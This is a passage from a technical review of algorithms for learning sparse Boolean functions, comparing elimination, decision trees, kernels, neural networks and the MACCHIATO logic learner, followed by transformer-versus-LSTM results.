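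One wrong label makes an equation false, and elimination spreads the error by adding equations together. With 10% noise, the chance that 100 examples are all correct is about 1 in 38,000. An experimenter could still draw new batches until one had no wrong labels, checking each solution on other examples. At n = 400, the chance that 400 examples are all correct is about 1 in 2 × 10^18. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that any method for noisy sparse parity needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, even if the noise is very small.

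Correlations tolerate noise much better, since 10% noise only multiplies them by 0.8. Cornacchia and Mossel point out that when the inputs are biased, single-bit correlations still reveal the support of a noisy parity.

Elimination also needs a target very close to a parity. The ten-bit parity with one flipped row is close enough, because it differs from a true parity on only 1 in 1,024 inputs. For n = 100, a batch of 110 examples gives the right set about 90% of the time, whereas single-bit tallies needed about 260,000 examples just for the signal to match the noise. On a typical random junta, the equations have no solution.

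### An algorithm for every junta

Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio combined correlations with elimination to learn every k-junta from uniform inputs and clean labels. Their algorithm also writes the Boolean function as a sum modulo 2 of ANDs, such as a + bc. The degree is the number of bits in the largest AND, so a parity has degree 1. If the degree is at most r, there are roughly n^r candidate ANDs, and elimination can find which ones appear.

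The algorithm relies on a fact from cryptography. If a function of k bits has zero correlation with every parity of between 1 and m bits, its degree is at most k − m. The proof is a counting argument:

1. The AND over a set S appears in the sum exactly when the function has an odd number of ones among the rows where all relevant bits outside S are 0.
2. If the correlations up to size m vanish, fixing any m bits leaves the same fraction of ones. Every block of rows obtained in this way therefore has the same number of ones.
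3. If S has more than k − m bits, its rows divide into an even number of such blocks. The total number of ones is then even, so the AND does not appear.

The learner first measures the function's correlation with every parity of up to m bits, which takes about n^m steps. If any correlation is nonzero, all the bits in that parity are relevant, and the learner fixes them and repeats the procedure on the remaining function. If all are zero, it solves for the ANDs of up to k − m bits, which takes about n^(2.4(k−m)) steps with fast matrix methods. The two step counts are equal when m is about 0.7k, which gives the n^(0.7k) running time mentioned earlier. Gregory Valiant later lowered the exponent to about 0.6k with a faster way of finding correlated sets.

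These are worst-case figures. For most random juntas, the learner finds single bits that correlate with the function's output, so it never has to examine large parities.

### Greedy decision trees

A decision tree tests one bit at each node and gives an answer at each leaf. Greedy algorithms grow the tree from the top and never revisit a choice. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach (2019), in *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions*, analyze ID3, a widely used example:

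1. If all examples at the node have the same label, make it a leaf with that label.
2. Otherwise, compute the gain of every unused bit.
3. Split on the bit with the largest gain, and repeat for both halves.

The gain measures how much purer the labels become after the split. Let p be the fraction of ones at the node, and p₀ and p₁ the fractions in the two halves. The gain is C(p) minus the average of C(p₀) and C(p₁), weighted by the size of each half, where C is an impurity function such as 2p(1 − p). In the three-bit example from the first section, p = 5/8, and splitting on a gives p₀ = 1/2 and p₁ = 3/4, so the gain is 0.469 − 0.4375, or about 0.03. For a parity of two or more bits, all three fractions are 1/2, so every bit has zero gain and chance determines the first split.

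Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, turned this observation into a lower bound. They study greedy regression trees, including the standard algorithm CART, which splits on the bit with the largest squared correlation with the label. For XOR, the parity of two bits, the path that a given input takes through the tree tests either relevant bit with probability at most

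2(log₂ T + 2)/(n − 1).

For n = 100, this is 24% with a thousand examples and 44% with a million. On all other paths, the tree's answer is unrelated to the true label. The number of examples needed therefore grows exponentially with n.

The proof compares the tree with one grown on the same data after the first relevant bit is deleted from every example. Without that bit, the label is independent of all the remaining bits, so the tree splits on them in random order. A tree grown on the full data follows the same path until it splits on the deleted bit. The same argument applies to the second relevant bit, and random splits rarely reach either one when n is large.

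Tan and colleagues extend the bound to random forests, which average many such trees, and to every target that lacks the merged-staircase property. In simulations with up to 50 bits and 32,768 examples, adding the small single-bit term 0.02·x1 to the XOR removed the exponential growth.

They also prove a near-converse, that CART needs only about 2^k log n examples if the target has the property and its coefficients are generic. But truth tables don't have generic coefficients, and terms can cancel partway down the tree. The three-bit example has eight nonzero coefficients, so it meets the staircase condition. Yet after a split on a, the outputs for a = 0 are 0, 1, 1, 0, which is the XOR of b and c. Splitting on b or c first also leaves an XOR, or its negation, in one of the halves. When n is large, the tree does no better than chance on half the inputs, and its accuracy stays near 75%.

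Greedy trees get stuck fairly often. Of the 256 three-bit tables, 56 (22%) always leave a greedy tree stuck somewhere, and another 48 do so or not depending on how the tree breaks a tie. Larger tables give a tree many more chances to get stuck. For k = 8, a tree that has split on six relevant bits along every path has 64 nodes, each with two relevant bits and so a four-row table left. A four-row table filled by coin flips is an XOR or its negation, where a greedy tree gets stuck, with probability 1/8. The earlier greedy choices will change this figure somewhat, but a few of the 64 nodes will probably be stuck.

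This problem gets worse as n grows. With n = 15, a stuck node has nine unused bits, two of them relevant, so random splits soon pick a relevant one. With n = 1,000, they rarely do. An experimenter who tests trees only at small n could easily miss the problem.

### When trees succeed and how they compare with networks

Biased inputs help trees, as they help networks. Brutzkus and colleagues prove that ID3 learns parities of up to log n bits from a polynomial number of examples if every bit's probability of being 1 is at least a fixed distance from 0, 1/2 and 1. For general juntas of that size, they start from any independent bits whose probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1 and shift each probability by a small random amount. With high probability, ID3 then builds a tree with no errors.

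The proof for general juntas shows that when the tree reaches a node by splitting on relevant bits, each remaining relevant bit is detectably correlated with the label there, unless the label is already constant. The random shift makes exact cancellations like the one in the three-bit example very unlikely. The usual random-junta recipe uses fair bits, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Brutzkus and colleagues asked whether gradient descent could learn juntas in the same setting. The 2025 theorem by Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, described in the previous section, shows that it can for a two-layer network trained one layer at a time.

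Tan and colleagues point out that in the regime of the 2022 staircase theorem, the same condition separates success from failure for both greedy trees and gradient training (again for generic coefficients). The match holds only in that regime. With longer training, networks do better than greedy trees on parity. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent using only the sign of each gradient learns a k-bit parity from about n^(k−1) examples, while greedy trees need exponentially many.

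The order reverses for staircases, which trees learn from about log n examples and networks from about n. Ranking the two methods on all targets would still depend on the unproved leap conjecture. The methods also differ on the three-bit example. The result of Joshi and colleagues covers every leap-1 function, so a network trained in their way learns this one in full.

The limitation comes from greedy growth, since a tree of depth k can represent any k-junta. Tan and colleagues show that the best-fitting tree of depth k, found by exhaustive optimization, learns every junta with an error of order 2^k (log n)/T, up to smaller terms. Two methods compromise between greedy and exhaustive search. The existing algorithm GUIDE tests pairs of bits before it splits, which solves XOR but not larger parities. Allowing splits on parities of up to k bits solves those as well, but each split then takes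 about T·n^k steps.

Jackson and Servedio (2004), in *Learning random log-depth decision trees under the uniform distribution*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that uses uniform inputs to learn all but a tiny fraction of random trees whose depth is proportional to log n. To choose a root, the algorithm fixes a candidate bit to each value and computes the single-bit coefficients of the remaining function. These coefficients are always integer multiples of a known power of 1/2. If the candidate is the root, the remaining trees are shallower, so all the multiples are even. For most other bits, at least one multiple is odd.

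Random trees differ from random juntas, though, because different branches usually test different bits. If a junta's truth table has an even number of ones, as half of all random tables do, all its single-bit coefficients are even multiples, so an irrelevant bit passes the test too. The result is therefore not a guarantee for random juntas.

### Kernels that treat all bits alike

A kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example. The experimenter chooses the similarity function, called the kernel, before training. Standard kernels depend only on how many bits match between two inputs, so a match on an irrelevant bit counts as much as a match on a relevant one.

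No fixed kernel can learn all sparse parities from few examples, because the functions it can produce span too few dimensions. With T training inputs, each of these functions is a weighted sum of T fixed functions, one for each input. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the shares of variance that such sums can explain, added over all C(n, k) parities, total at most T. The average share is therefore at most T/C(n, k). For n = 40, k = 4 and T = 1,000, this is 1.1%. Barak and colleagues state a related limit, that no fixed kernel comparable in size to the small networks they studied can fit all sparse parities with a large margin.

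Random juntas are also hard for fixed kernels, although most have single-bit correlations. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, review results showing that with between n^p and n^(p+1) examples, a standard kernel method learns only the Fourier terms of up to p bits. In a random table on eight bits, the terms of at most two bits account for an average of 37/256, or about 14%, of the total squared coefficients. For n = 40, the range for p = 2 is 1,600 to 64,000 examples. If the theory applies at this size, the kernel would miss most of the function at several thousand examples, while the known-support ceiling is already 99% at T = 1,000.

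### Kernels that learn which bits matter

A poor fit can still show which bits matter. Zhu and colleagues use this in a method that repeats four steps:

1. Fit the kernel method to a fresh sample, with all bits weighted equally in the first round.
2. For each bit, average the squared derivative of the fitted function over the sample.
3. Use these averages as the new weights, adding a small constant so that no bit's weight becomes zero.
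4. Rescale the weights and fit again with the reweighted inputs.

For x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2x3, the first fit misses the triple product, but its derivatives identify the three relevant bits. The second fit concentrates on those bits and recovers the product. For x1 + x2 + x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4, the first round finds x1 and x2, and later rounds add x3 and x4. The kernel method learns in stages, much as a network does on a staircase function.

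Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of relevant bits, slightly more than n^(leap−1/2) examples per round are enough. If the conjectured rates for networks hold, this exponent is 1/2 lower than a network's on leap-1 targets and 1/2 higher on larger leaps. The theorem doesn't need generic coefficients, because the derivatives measure sums of squared coefficients, which can't cancel. It therefore covers the three-bit example on which greedy trees fail.

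In experiments with 100 to 500 input bits, the reweighted kernel usually had lower error than fully connected networks, including on a leap-2 target. Zhu and colleagues tried a range of network widths, depths and learning rates and reported the lowest test loss, which favored the networks. But accuracy was still improving at the largest widths and depths they tried, so larger networks might have narrowed the gap. The kernel also drew a new sample in every round, which could favor it if those samples add up to more data than the networks were trained on.

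Their method adapts an earlier one, the recursive feature machine, which uses a matrix built from products of derivatives instead of separate weights, so it can also find combinations of inputs that matter together. When Zhu and colleagues applied a random rotation to the inputs, a version with fresh samples gradually found the relevant directions, but it needed more examples and about 40 rounds instead of 10. For a junta, the relevant directions are single bits, so separate weights are enough.

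### How the choice of opponent affects a benchmark

The table shows how the number of examples grows with n when k is fixed, the inputs are uniform and the labels are clean. It ignores factors that depend only on k. The random-junta column applies when the junta's truth table has leap 1. The network entries are for specific training procedures and have not been proved for standard training.

| Method | Random junta | Parity of k ≥ 2 bits |
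|---|---|---|
| Subset search | log n | log n |
| Gaussian elimination | usually fails | n |
| Greedy tree | log n, unless nodes get stuck | exponential in n |
| Fixed kernel | up to n^k for all terms | n^k |
| Reweighted kernel | just above n^(1/2) | just above n^(k−1/2) |
| Two-layer network | n | n^(k−1) |

On a ten-bit parity with n = 100, a network would do much worse than Gaussian elimination, which needs about 110 examples and a fraction of a second. Given enough training, the same network would beat a greedy tree. With 10% label noise, plain elimination no longer works, and subset search would take months. None of these results would justify a general claim about gradient training and structured learning, and neither would a comparison with a logic minimizer such as Espresso.

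The methods also start with different information. Elimination assumes that the target is a parity, and subset search assumes a junta with a known k, though it can try k = 1, 2, 3 in turn. A network or a greedy tree makes neither assumption. If subset search beats a network at n = 23 and k = 8, part of its advantage comes from having the right k and part from testing up to 490,314 sets. To separate these effects, an experimenter can also run a reweighted kernel, which isn't given k, and report each method's computing time alongside its accuracy.

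## A direct comparison of logic learning and gradient training

Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared their logic-based learner, MACCHIATO, with a classical logic minimizer and gradient-trained ReLU networks on the same random juntas, using the same training examples. MACCHIATO looks for influential bits, fits logical formulas to them, and converts the result into a ReLU network whose computation is known in advance. The gradient-trained networks were more accurate than MACCHIATO in seven of the eleven settings and less accurate in the other four. Simple arithmetic explains most of this pattern. It also suggests that the ranking depended heavily on one MACCHIATO parameter, and possibly on the size of the networks in the comparison.

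### How MACCHIATO finds a formula

The method repeats five steps:

1. Estimate the influence of every bit. To do this, find all pairs of training inputs that differ in that bit and no other, and compute the fraction of pairs whose labels differ. A bit without any such pair gets an estimate of 0.
2. Keep the bits with positive estimates, up to a fixed number called the projection budget. If too many bits qualify, keep those with the largest estimates.
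3. Build a small truth table over these bits. Training examples that agree on all of them share a row, and the majority label becomes the row's output. Mark tied and empty rows as "don't care".
4. Run the logic minimizer Espresso on the table to get a formula.
5. Mark the training examples that the current prediction gets wrong, treat these marks as the new labels, and start again.

The final prediction is the XOR of the formulas from all stages. Each new formula predicts where the previous prediction is wrong, and the XOR flips the output there. The procedure stops when no training errors remain, when no bit has a positive estimate, or after 20 stages.

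Espresso dates from the early 1980s, and engineers use it to simplify digital circuits. It turns a truth table into an OR of ANDs that matches every specified row. The program starts with one AND for each row with output 1. It drops conditions from each AND as long as the AND still excludes all rows with output 0, and then deletes any ANDs that the others make unnecessary. It then narrows some ANDs and repeats the cycle, because a different expansion may give a shorter formula. The result isn't guaranteed to be the shortest possible. For the three-bit example from the first section, the shortest formula of this kind is

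(a AND c) OR (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT b AND c) OR (NOT a AND b AND NOT c).

Ghoukasian and Kratsios could also run Espresso once on all n bits, but their implementation then needs a table with 2^n entries. With a budget of six bits, each table has only 64 entries.

They prove an error bound for a version of MACCHIATO that uses fresh examples at every stage. It assumes that the influence estimates are accurate enough to rank the bits correctly and that the errors left at each stage depend on at most S bits. The bound is then a constant times

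√( m · (2^S + S(1 + ln(n/S)) + ln(m/δ)) / T ),

where m is the maximum number of stages and δ is the allowed probability of failure in fitting the formulas. For S = 8, n = 15, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.52, even with a single stage and a constant of 1. Random guessing has an error of 0.5. The bound therefore describes how the error shrinks as T grows, but at the sizes in the experiments it guarantees nothing.

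### What the certificate covers

The second part of MACCHIATO replaces every gate in the formula with a few ReLU units. Write σ for the ReLU and s for the number of ones among a gate's r inputs. Then

- AND = σ(s − r + 1) − σ(s − r)
- OR = σ(s) − σ(s − 1)
- XOR = σ(s) − 2σ(s − 1) + 2σ(s − 2) − …, ending with the term in σ(s − r + 1).

These identities are exact when all inputs are 0 or 1. For a two-input AND, s = 2 gives σ(1) − σ(0) = 1, while s = 1 gives σ(0) − σ(−1) = 0.

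If the formula has P ANDs in total and comes from M stages, the compiled network has layers of 2n, 2P, 2M, M and 1 units. The first layer holds the n bits and their negations, the second computes the ANDs, the third the ORs, and the last two the XOR. The three-bit example has four ANDs and one stage, so with n = 10 its layers have 20, 8, 2, 1 and 1 units.

The certificate lists the selected bits and the formula for each stage, and the units that compute each gate. It guarantees that the network and the formula agree on all 2^n inputs. Because the formula comes before the network, nobody has to work out what the network computes.

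Ghoukasian and Kratsios state several limits of the certificate. It gives a meaning to small groups of units, but not to every individual unit. It applies only to inputs of 0 and 1, although the network also accepts other numbers. Further gradient training can invalidate it. Most importantly, it doesn't show that the formula matches the target. In one of their settings, the certified network was right on only 61% of inputs, but the certificate was as valid as in the setting with 99% accuracy.

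An exact formula can also be too long to understand. There are 2^256 truth tables on eight bits, so most of them need a description of about 256 bits in any notation, as long as the table itself. For a random junta, the certificate identifies the bits that the network uses, but the rest of the formula can't be much simpler than a list of outputs.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test for individual units. They trained networks on complete truth tables and counted the hidden units that take at most two values over all inputs, arguing that a unit with three values can't stand for true or false. About 20% of the hidden units in ordinary ReLU networks passed, compared with all the units in their circuit-based model.

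However, some units in MACCHIATO's compiled networks would fail this test. In the three-bit example, the unit σ(s) in the OR gate equals 3 on the input 101, where three of the four ANDs are true. It equals 1 on the other inputs with output 1, and 0 on the rest. The unit takes three values, yet its gate has an exact logical meaning. A low share of two-valued units is therefore weak evidence that a network's computation has no logical description.

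### The eleven configurations

For each configuration, Ghoukasian and Kratsios drew 20 random juntas and 20 training sets, with clean labels and no repeated inputs. They trained the networks with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Training lasted 1,000 passes over the data in configurations 1–9 and one pass in configurations 10 and 11. The table gives mean test accuracy, measured for MACCHIATO after up to 20 stages.

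| Config. | n | k | T | Budget | MACCHIATO | Espresso on all bits | Trained ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.842 | 0.965 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.848 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 4,000 | 6 | 0.838 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 4,000 | 6 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 23 | 8 | 4,000 | 6 | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 500 | 6 | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.721 |
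| 7 | 15 | 8 | 500 | 6 | 0.691 | 0.651 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 15 | 8 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.993 | 0.839 | 0.727 |
| 9 | 20 | 15 | 32,768 | 10 | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.577 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | all 2^20 | 6 | 0.918 | timeout | 1.000 |
| 11 | 21 | 10 | all 2^21 | 8 | 0.904 | timeout | 1.000 |

The trained network outperformed MACCHIATO in configurations 1–5, 10 and 11, and did worse in 6–9. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1, were less accurate than the ReLU networks in every configuration except 9, where the two were practically equal.

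Espresso on all bits was at least as accurate as the trained network in each of the first eight configurations. This column is more informative than MACCHIATO's about whether a logic-based method can compete with gradient training on random juntas. But Espresso was much slower, averaging 578 seconds at n = 23, compared with 45 for the network and about one for MACCHIATO. In configurations 10 and 11, it didn't finish within three hours, perhaps partly because the implementation stores an entry for every possible input.

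Configurations 10 and 11 measure reconstruction, because the training set contains every input with its correct label. A lookup table would score 100%. The trained networks reached that score in 8 and 25 seconds, while MACCHIATO took 14 and 30 minutes and got 8% and 10% of the inputs wrong.

A smaller overlap between the training and test sets affects the other scores. For n = 12 and n = 15, the test set contains every possible input, so it includes the training examples. In configuration 1, these make up 24% of the test set, so a learner that memorized them and guessed on the rest would score 62%.

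### Why the ranking changes

The next table is arithmetic from the settings above. Ghoukasian and Kratsios do not report these numbers.

| Config. | Examples per truth-table row | One-bit pairs per bit | Known-support ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 122 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 122 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 244 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 7.6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 31 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 0.93 |
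| 8 | 3.9 | 15 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 512 | 0.82 |

The first column of numbers is T/2^k. The number of one-bit pairs for each bit is about T²/2^(n+1), because there are 2^(n−1) possible pairs and the chance that both inputs are in the training set is about (T/2^n)². The ceiling differs slightly from the formula in the first section because the training inputs never repeat. A row of the truth table covers 2^(n−k) inputs, and the chance that none of them are in the training set is about (1 − T/2^n)^(2^(n−k)). The expected error is half of this chance.

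MACCHIATO's budget reaches k only in configuration 8. With a budget of six bits for an 8-junta, each row of the small table combines four rows of the true one. The four outputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so predicting the majority output is correct for an average of 2.75 of the four rows, or 69%. Except in configuration 5, the reported accuracy after one stage was close to this, ranging from 0.67 to 0.72 for 8-juntas with this budget. The higher values are possible because the method keeps the most influential bits instead of a typical set.

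Later stages recover part of the lost accuracy. In configuration 10, accuracy rose from 0.723 after one stage to 0.843 after five and 0.918 after 20. A known result about Reed–Muller codes implies that an XOR of formulas that use six bits each could match any eight-bit table on at least 254 of its 256 rows. MACCHIATO had the complete table in this configuration, so most of the remaining error comes from fitting the formulas greedily, one stage at a time.

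In configuration 8, the budget is large enough, and MACCHIATO's score of 0.993 is essentially at the ceiling of 0.991. The ceiling is an average over random tables, so a mean over 20 targets can be slightly higher. The trained network scored 0.727. A score of about 0.75 or more requires using all eight relevant bits, so we can't tell from this slightly lower score whether the network missed some bits or found all eight and still got much of the table wrong.

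A larger budget would probably have changed the results in several other settings. With a budget of eight, configurations 1, 3 and 6 have enough pairs to identify all the relevant bits almost every time, so MACCHIATO should reach about 0.99, 1.00 and 0.94. It would then beat the trained network in configuration 1, where it lost. The table for Espresso would grow from 64 rows to 256, which is still small. The budget doesn't have to equal k. With clean labels, an irrelevant bit never gets a positive estimate, so a budget of 12 would select the same eight bits.

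Influence estimates work only if the training set contains enough pairs. Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested how much the estimates matter by selecting bits at random instead. Accuracy fell in every configuration, and in configuration 8 it dropped from 0.993 to 0.538, because a random set of eight bits out of 15 is almost never the right one.

In configuration 5, each bit has about one pair on average. A relevant bit with influence 1/2 has about a 38% chance of at least one disagreeing pair, so MACCHIATO should find about three of the eight bits. With three or four of those bits, a learner can average 57% or 60%, and the reported score was 61%. A larger budget wouldn't help in configuration 5, but configuration 4 has about eight pairs per bit with the same k and T, and there a budget of eight would be enough to find the full support in roughly 83% of draws.

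This problem gets worse quickly as n grows. Keeping 15 pairs per bit at n = 40 would require nearly six million training examples. With that many examples, the average single-bit correlation of a random 8-junta would be about 150 times the sampling noise, so a simple tally would find most of the relevant bits with far less data. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that a modest number of pairs is enough to estimate all influences, but they assume that the learner observes both inputs of every pair, which random examples rarely provide when n is large.

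The trained network did best where it had about 16 examples for each row of the truth table. With about four or fewer, it fell far below the ceiling, except in configuration 1, where the gap was only 0.08. In configurations 6 and 7, a learner that knew the support would reach 0.94 and 0.93, but the network reached 0.72 and 0.63. Some learners can get close to these ceilings, so the network needed more examples than the task requires, and scarce data doesn't fully explain its errors.

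Configurations 1 and 8 show the two methods' different weaknesses most clearly, because both use eight relevant bits and 1,000 examples. Configuration 8 adds three irrelevant bits and raises the budget from six to eight. With these changes, the network's accuracy fell from 0.917 to 0.727, while MACCHIATO's rose from 0.842 to 0.993.

In configuration 9, MACCHIATO scored highest, but all three methods were more than 0.2 below the ceiling of 0.82. With 512 pairs per bit, MACCHIATO could easily have identified all 15 relevant bits, but the budget allowed only ten per stage.

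### Clean labels

MACCHIATO's way of choosing bits depends strongly on noiseless labels, because a single disagreeing pair proves that a bit is relevant only without noise. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the labels of a pair that differs only in an irrelevant bit still disagree 18% of the time, compared with 50% for a relevant bit with influence 1/2.

With configuration 8's 15 pairs per bit, an irrelevant bit would have nearly three disagreeing pairs on average, and a relevant one between seven and eight. Almost every irrelevant bit would get a positive estimate. The estimates would vary so much that an irrelevant bit would often rank above the weakest relevant one, and a budget of eight would then leave out a relevant bit. MACCHIATO has a threshold that can exclude weak bits, but Ghoukasian and Kratsios set it to zero in all their experiments. Noise would also cause errors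 in the trained networks and make exact logic minimization harder, so it isn't clear how the ranking of the methods would change.

### Were the trained networks a fair opponent?

Each trained network had the same number of hidden layers, and the same number of units in each layer, as the network MACCHIATO compiled for the same target. Neither network has more units, which seems fair, but the size of the trained network depends on how MACCHIATO's run went. The hidden layers have 2n, 2P, 2M and M units, so the last two are narrowest when MACCHIATO finishes in the fewest stages.

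Ghoukasian and Kratsios don't list M for configuration 8, but it was probably 1. Once MACCHIATO selects all eight relevant bits, its first formula matches every training label and the stopping rule ends the run. The reported accuracy fits this, because it was 0.993 after one stage and hadn't changed after five or 20. If M was 1, the trained network had hidden layers of 30, 2P, 2 and 1 units, so everything it computed about the input had to pass through two numbers and then through one.

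The compiled network shows that a single unit can represent the right answer, but relying on one unit can make training unreliable. If the unit outputs 0 on every input, no gradient reaches the earlier layers and the network's output stays constant across inputs. The unit's inputs are never negative, so it starts in this state whenever its two weights and its bias are all negative. If weights and biases are equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen in at least one run in eight.

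The reported results don't show such failures. A constant network would score about 50%, and a standard deviation of 0.027 around a mean of 0.727 rules out a score that low in any of the 20 runs. The chance of 20 runs without such a failure is at most 7%. This may have been luck, the starting weights may have avoided the problem, or the trained networks may have been wider than inferred. Running the published code and printing the width of each layer should show how wide they were.

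Some indirect evidence also suggests that width mattered. Going from 12 to 15 input bits lowered the accuracy of Espresso on all bits by 0.13, both at T = 500 (configurations 6 and 7) and at T = 1,000 (configurations 1 and 8). The trained network lost 0.10 in the first case and 0.19 in the second, where it may have had the one-unit layer. This is consistent with the narrow layer reducing accuracy, but two comparisons can't establish it.

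The one-unit layer can't explain the results in configurations 6, 7 and 9, where the budget was smaller than k, so one stage almost certainly couldn't fit all the training labels. In configuration 9, accuracy kept rising over many stages, so the narrowest hidden layer probably had close to 20 units.

The number of training steps is a less likely explanation for the low score in configuration 8. With batches of 256, the network received 4,000 updates there and 4,096 in configuration 10, where it reached 100%. Configuration 8 reused the same thousand examples, while nearly every update in configuration 10 used new ones.

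The choice of baseline can also affect the measured gap between models. Li and colleagues compared their circuit-based model with ReLU networks under three matching rules, scoring each model by the share of targets for which it reproduced the whole truth table. Their model reached 97.1%, while the networks reached 98.7% with an average of 368 parameters and 99.9% with 1,154. The networks scored higher under all three rules, but their lead grew from 1.6 percentage points for the smallest networks to 2.8 for the largest.

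*Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) varied the training method across its baselines, which include plain Adam, a version that limits the size and number of each unit's incoming weights, and AdamW, which adds weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, which can discourage a network from relying on irrelevant bits. Ghoukasian and Kratsios used no weight decay and a single learning rate, so their results apply to one training recipe at widths that MACCHIATO determined. A wider network with weight decay might do better with few examples.

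The comparison also omits decision trees and subset search. Subset search is the more important omission, because it needs so few examples that it would probably reach the ceiling in all of the first eight configurations. It doesn't depend on one-bit pairs, so even configuration 5 would be manageable.

Without subset search in the comparison, it is hard to tell whether MACCHIATO's advantage with few examples comes from logic or from restricting the search to a small set of bits. In configuration 8, it seems to come from the restriction. Once the method has the right eight bits, it copies the outputs of the observed rows, and Espresso affects only the missing ones. The missing outputs are independent coin flips, so Espresso's preference for short formulas gives the same expected accuracy as filling those rows with zeros.

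## Comparing transformers, recurrent networks and MLPs on sparse Boolean tasks

The gradient-trained networks in the previous section were all MLPs. In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues compared two other architectures and found that transformers learned sparse Boolean functions almost perfectly, even from noisy labels, while recurrent networks memorized their training data. They also found that transformers are biased towards functions of low sensitivity, and suggested that this might partly explain why they work so well in practice. Three papers from 2026 narrow these claims by showing that the ranking of architectures depends on the target, the kind of noise, the amount of data and the length of training.

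### Transformers and LSTMs on the same targets

Most of the recurrent networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads the bits one at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-size vector. By 2022, transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language tasks, but LSTMs still did better on several artificial tasks, including computing the parity of the whole input.

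The main test was the parity of four bits out of 40, with 30,000 training examples. Transformers generalized well, while LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed near 50% on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned the function easily and transformers struggled even to fit the training data. An LSTM can compute the full parity by storing one bit and flipping it at every 1. For a sparse parity, it also has to keep track of its position in the string.

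One experiment combined both tasks in a single data set of 15,000 30-bit strings. The first bit determined whether the label was the parity of the whole string or of only four bits. LSTMs fitted every training label but learned only the full parity, and their accuracy on new examples of the sparse parity was at chance. Transformers learned only the sparse parity, and their training accuracy settled around 75%, as expected from a network that is correct on one half of the data and at chance on the other. Since both architectures were trained on the same data, this is probably the clearest evidence that they tend to learn different functions.

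The random juntas had k = 5 and n between 30 and 200. LSTMs generalized well on some of them when the labels were clean and n was below 150. With n = 50 and 10% wrong labels, transformers learned all ten targets perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels too and scored below 75% on clean data. Bhattamishra and colleagues spent about 400 GPU hours looking for LSTM settings that would learn the sparse parity. Stronger regularization only slowed the overfitting, and at higher levels it stopped the LSTM from fitting the data at all.

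The transformers' advantage had limits. With n = 20 and k = 4, LSTMs also learned the sparse parity. With n = 40, transformers could learn it from 2,500 examples, but with 1,000 they overfitted in every run. With n = 100 and k = 5, no transformer generalized well. The two architectures also performed about equally when the input had a meaningless third symbol scattered through it, so that the relevant bits no longer had fixed positions.

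### Measuring the preference for low sensitivity

Bhattamishra and colleagues divide sensitivity by n. On this scale, a random function of all n bits has a value near 0.5, the parity of all n bits has a value of 1, and the parity of four bits out of 40 has a value of 0.1.

Among untrained networks with every weight drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had sensitivities near 0, while those of LSTMs were much higher, though still below 0.5. About 1 in 30,000 of 10 million small LSTMs computed the five-bit parity, while none of 10 million transformers did. With the initial weights usually used in training, both architectures had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller.

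They then trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with coin-flip labels. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but it was lower in the transformers once they had fitted all the labels. Random labels follow no rule, so this experiment shows only how each network labels unseen inputs, and neither network's labels are more correct.

Bhattamishra and colleagues reject the idea that the preference for low sensitivity directly explains transformers' success on sparse functions. Their test case, parity, is the most sensitive of all four-bit juntas, so this preference would favor almost any other function of those bits. At most, it could help a transformer avoid functions that memorize the examples using all 40 bits.

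They also trained both architectures to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To estimate sensitivity, they replaced one word at a time with a random word and measured how much the output changed. Sensitivity again rose during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

### When noise is in the inputs

Noise can also affect the inputs rather than the labels. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string and then flipped each input bit with probability p. They trained networks on the noisy strings and tested whether they predicted correctly on clean ones.

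For parity, flipping each input bit independently with probability p is equivalent to adding label noise. The parity changes when an odd number of the k relevant bits flip, which happens with probability (1 − (1 − 2p)^k)/2 for every input. For k = 4 and p = 0.1, this is 29.5%, so the data look exactly like clean inputs with 29.5% wrong labels. The best rule for the noisy strings is still the parity itself. The same is true of majority on an odd number of bits, although flips are more likely to change the answer when the vote is close.

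Transformers did well on both majority and parity tasks. When trained on 2,000 examples of the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest flip rates. On the parity of four bits out of 20, the two architectures succeeded about equally often without noise, but only transformers learned the function from noisy inputs.

Most other juntas behave differently, as the three-bit example from the first section shows. Its output is 1 on five of the eight rows. At p = 0.2, the function itself is still the best rule for noisy inputs, but above about p = 0.27, the best rule is to always answer 1. At p = 0.3, the constant answer is right on 62.5% of the noisy examples, while the true function is right on only 60.2%. A network that minimizes its error on these data will therefore have sensitivity 0 instead of 9/4, and will be wrong on three of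 the eight rows on clean inputs.

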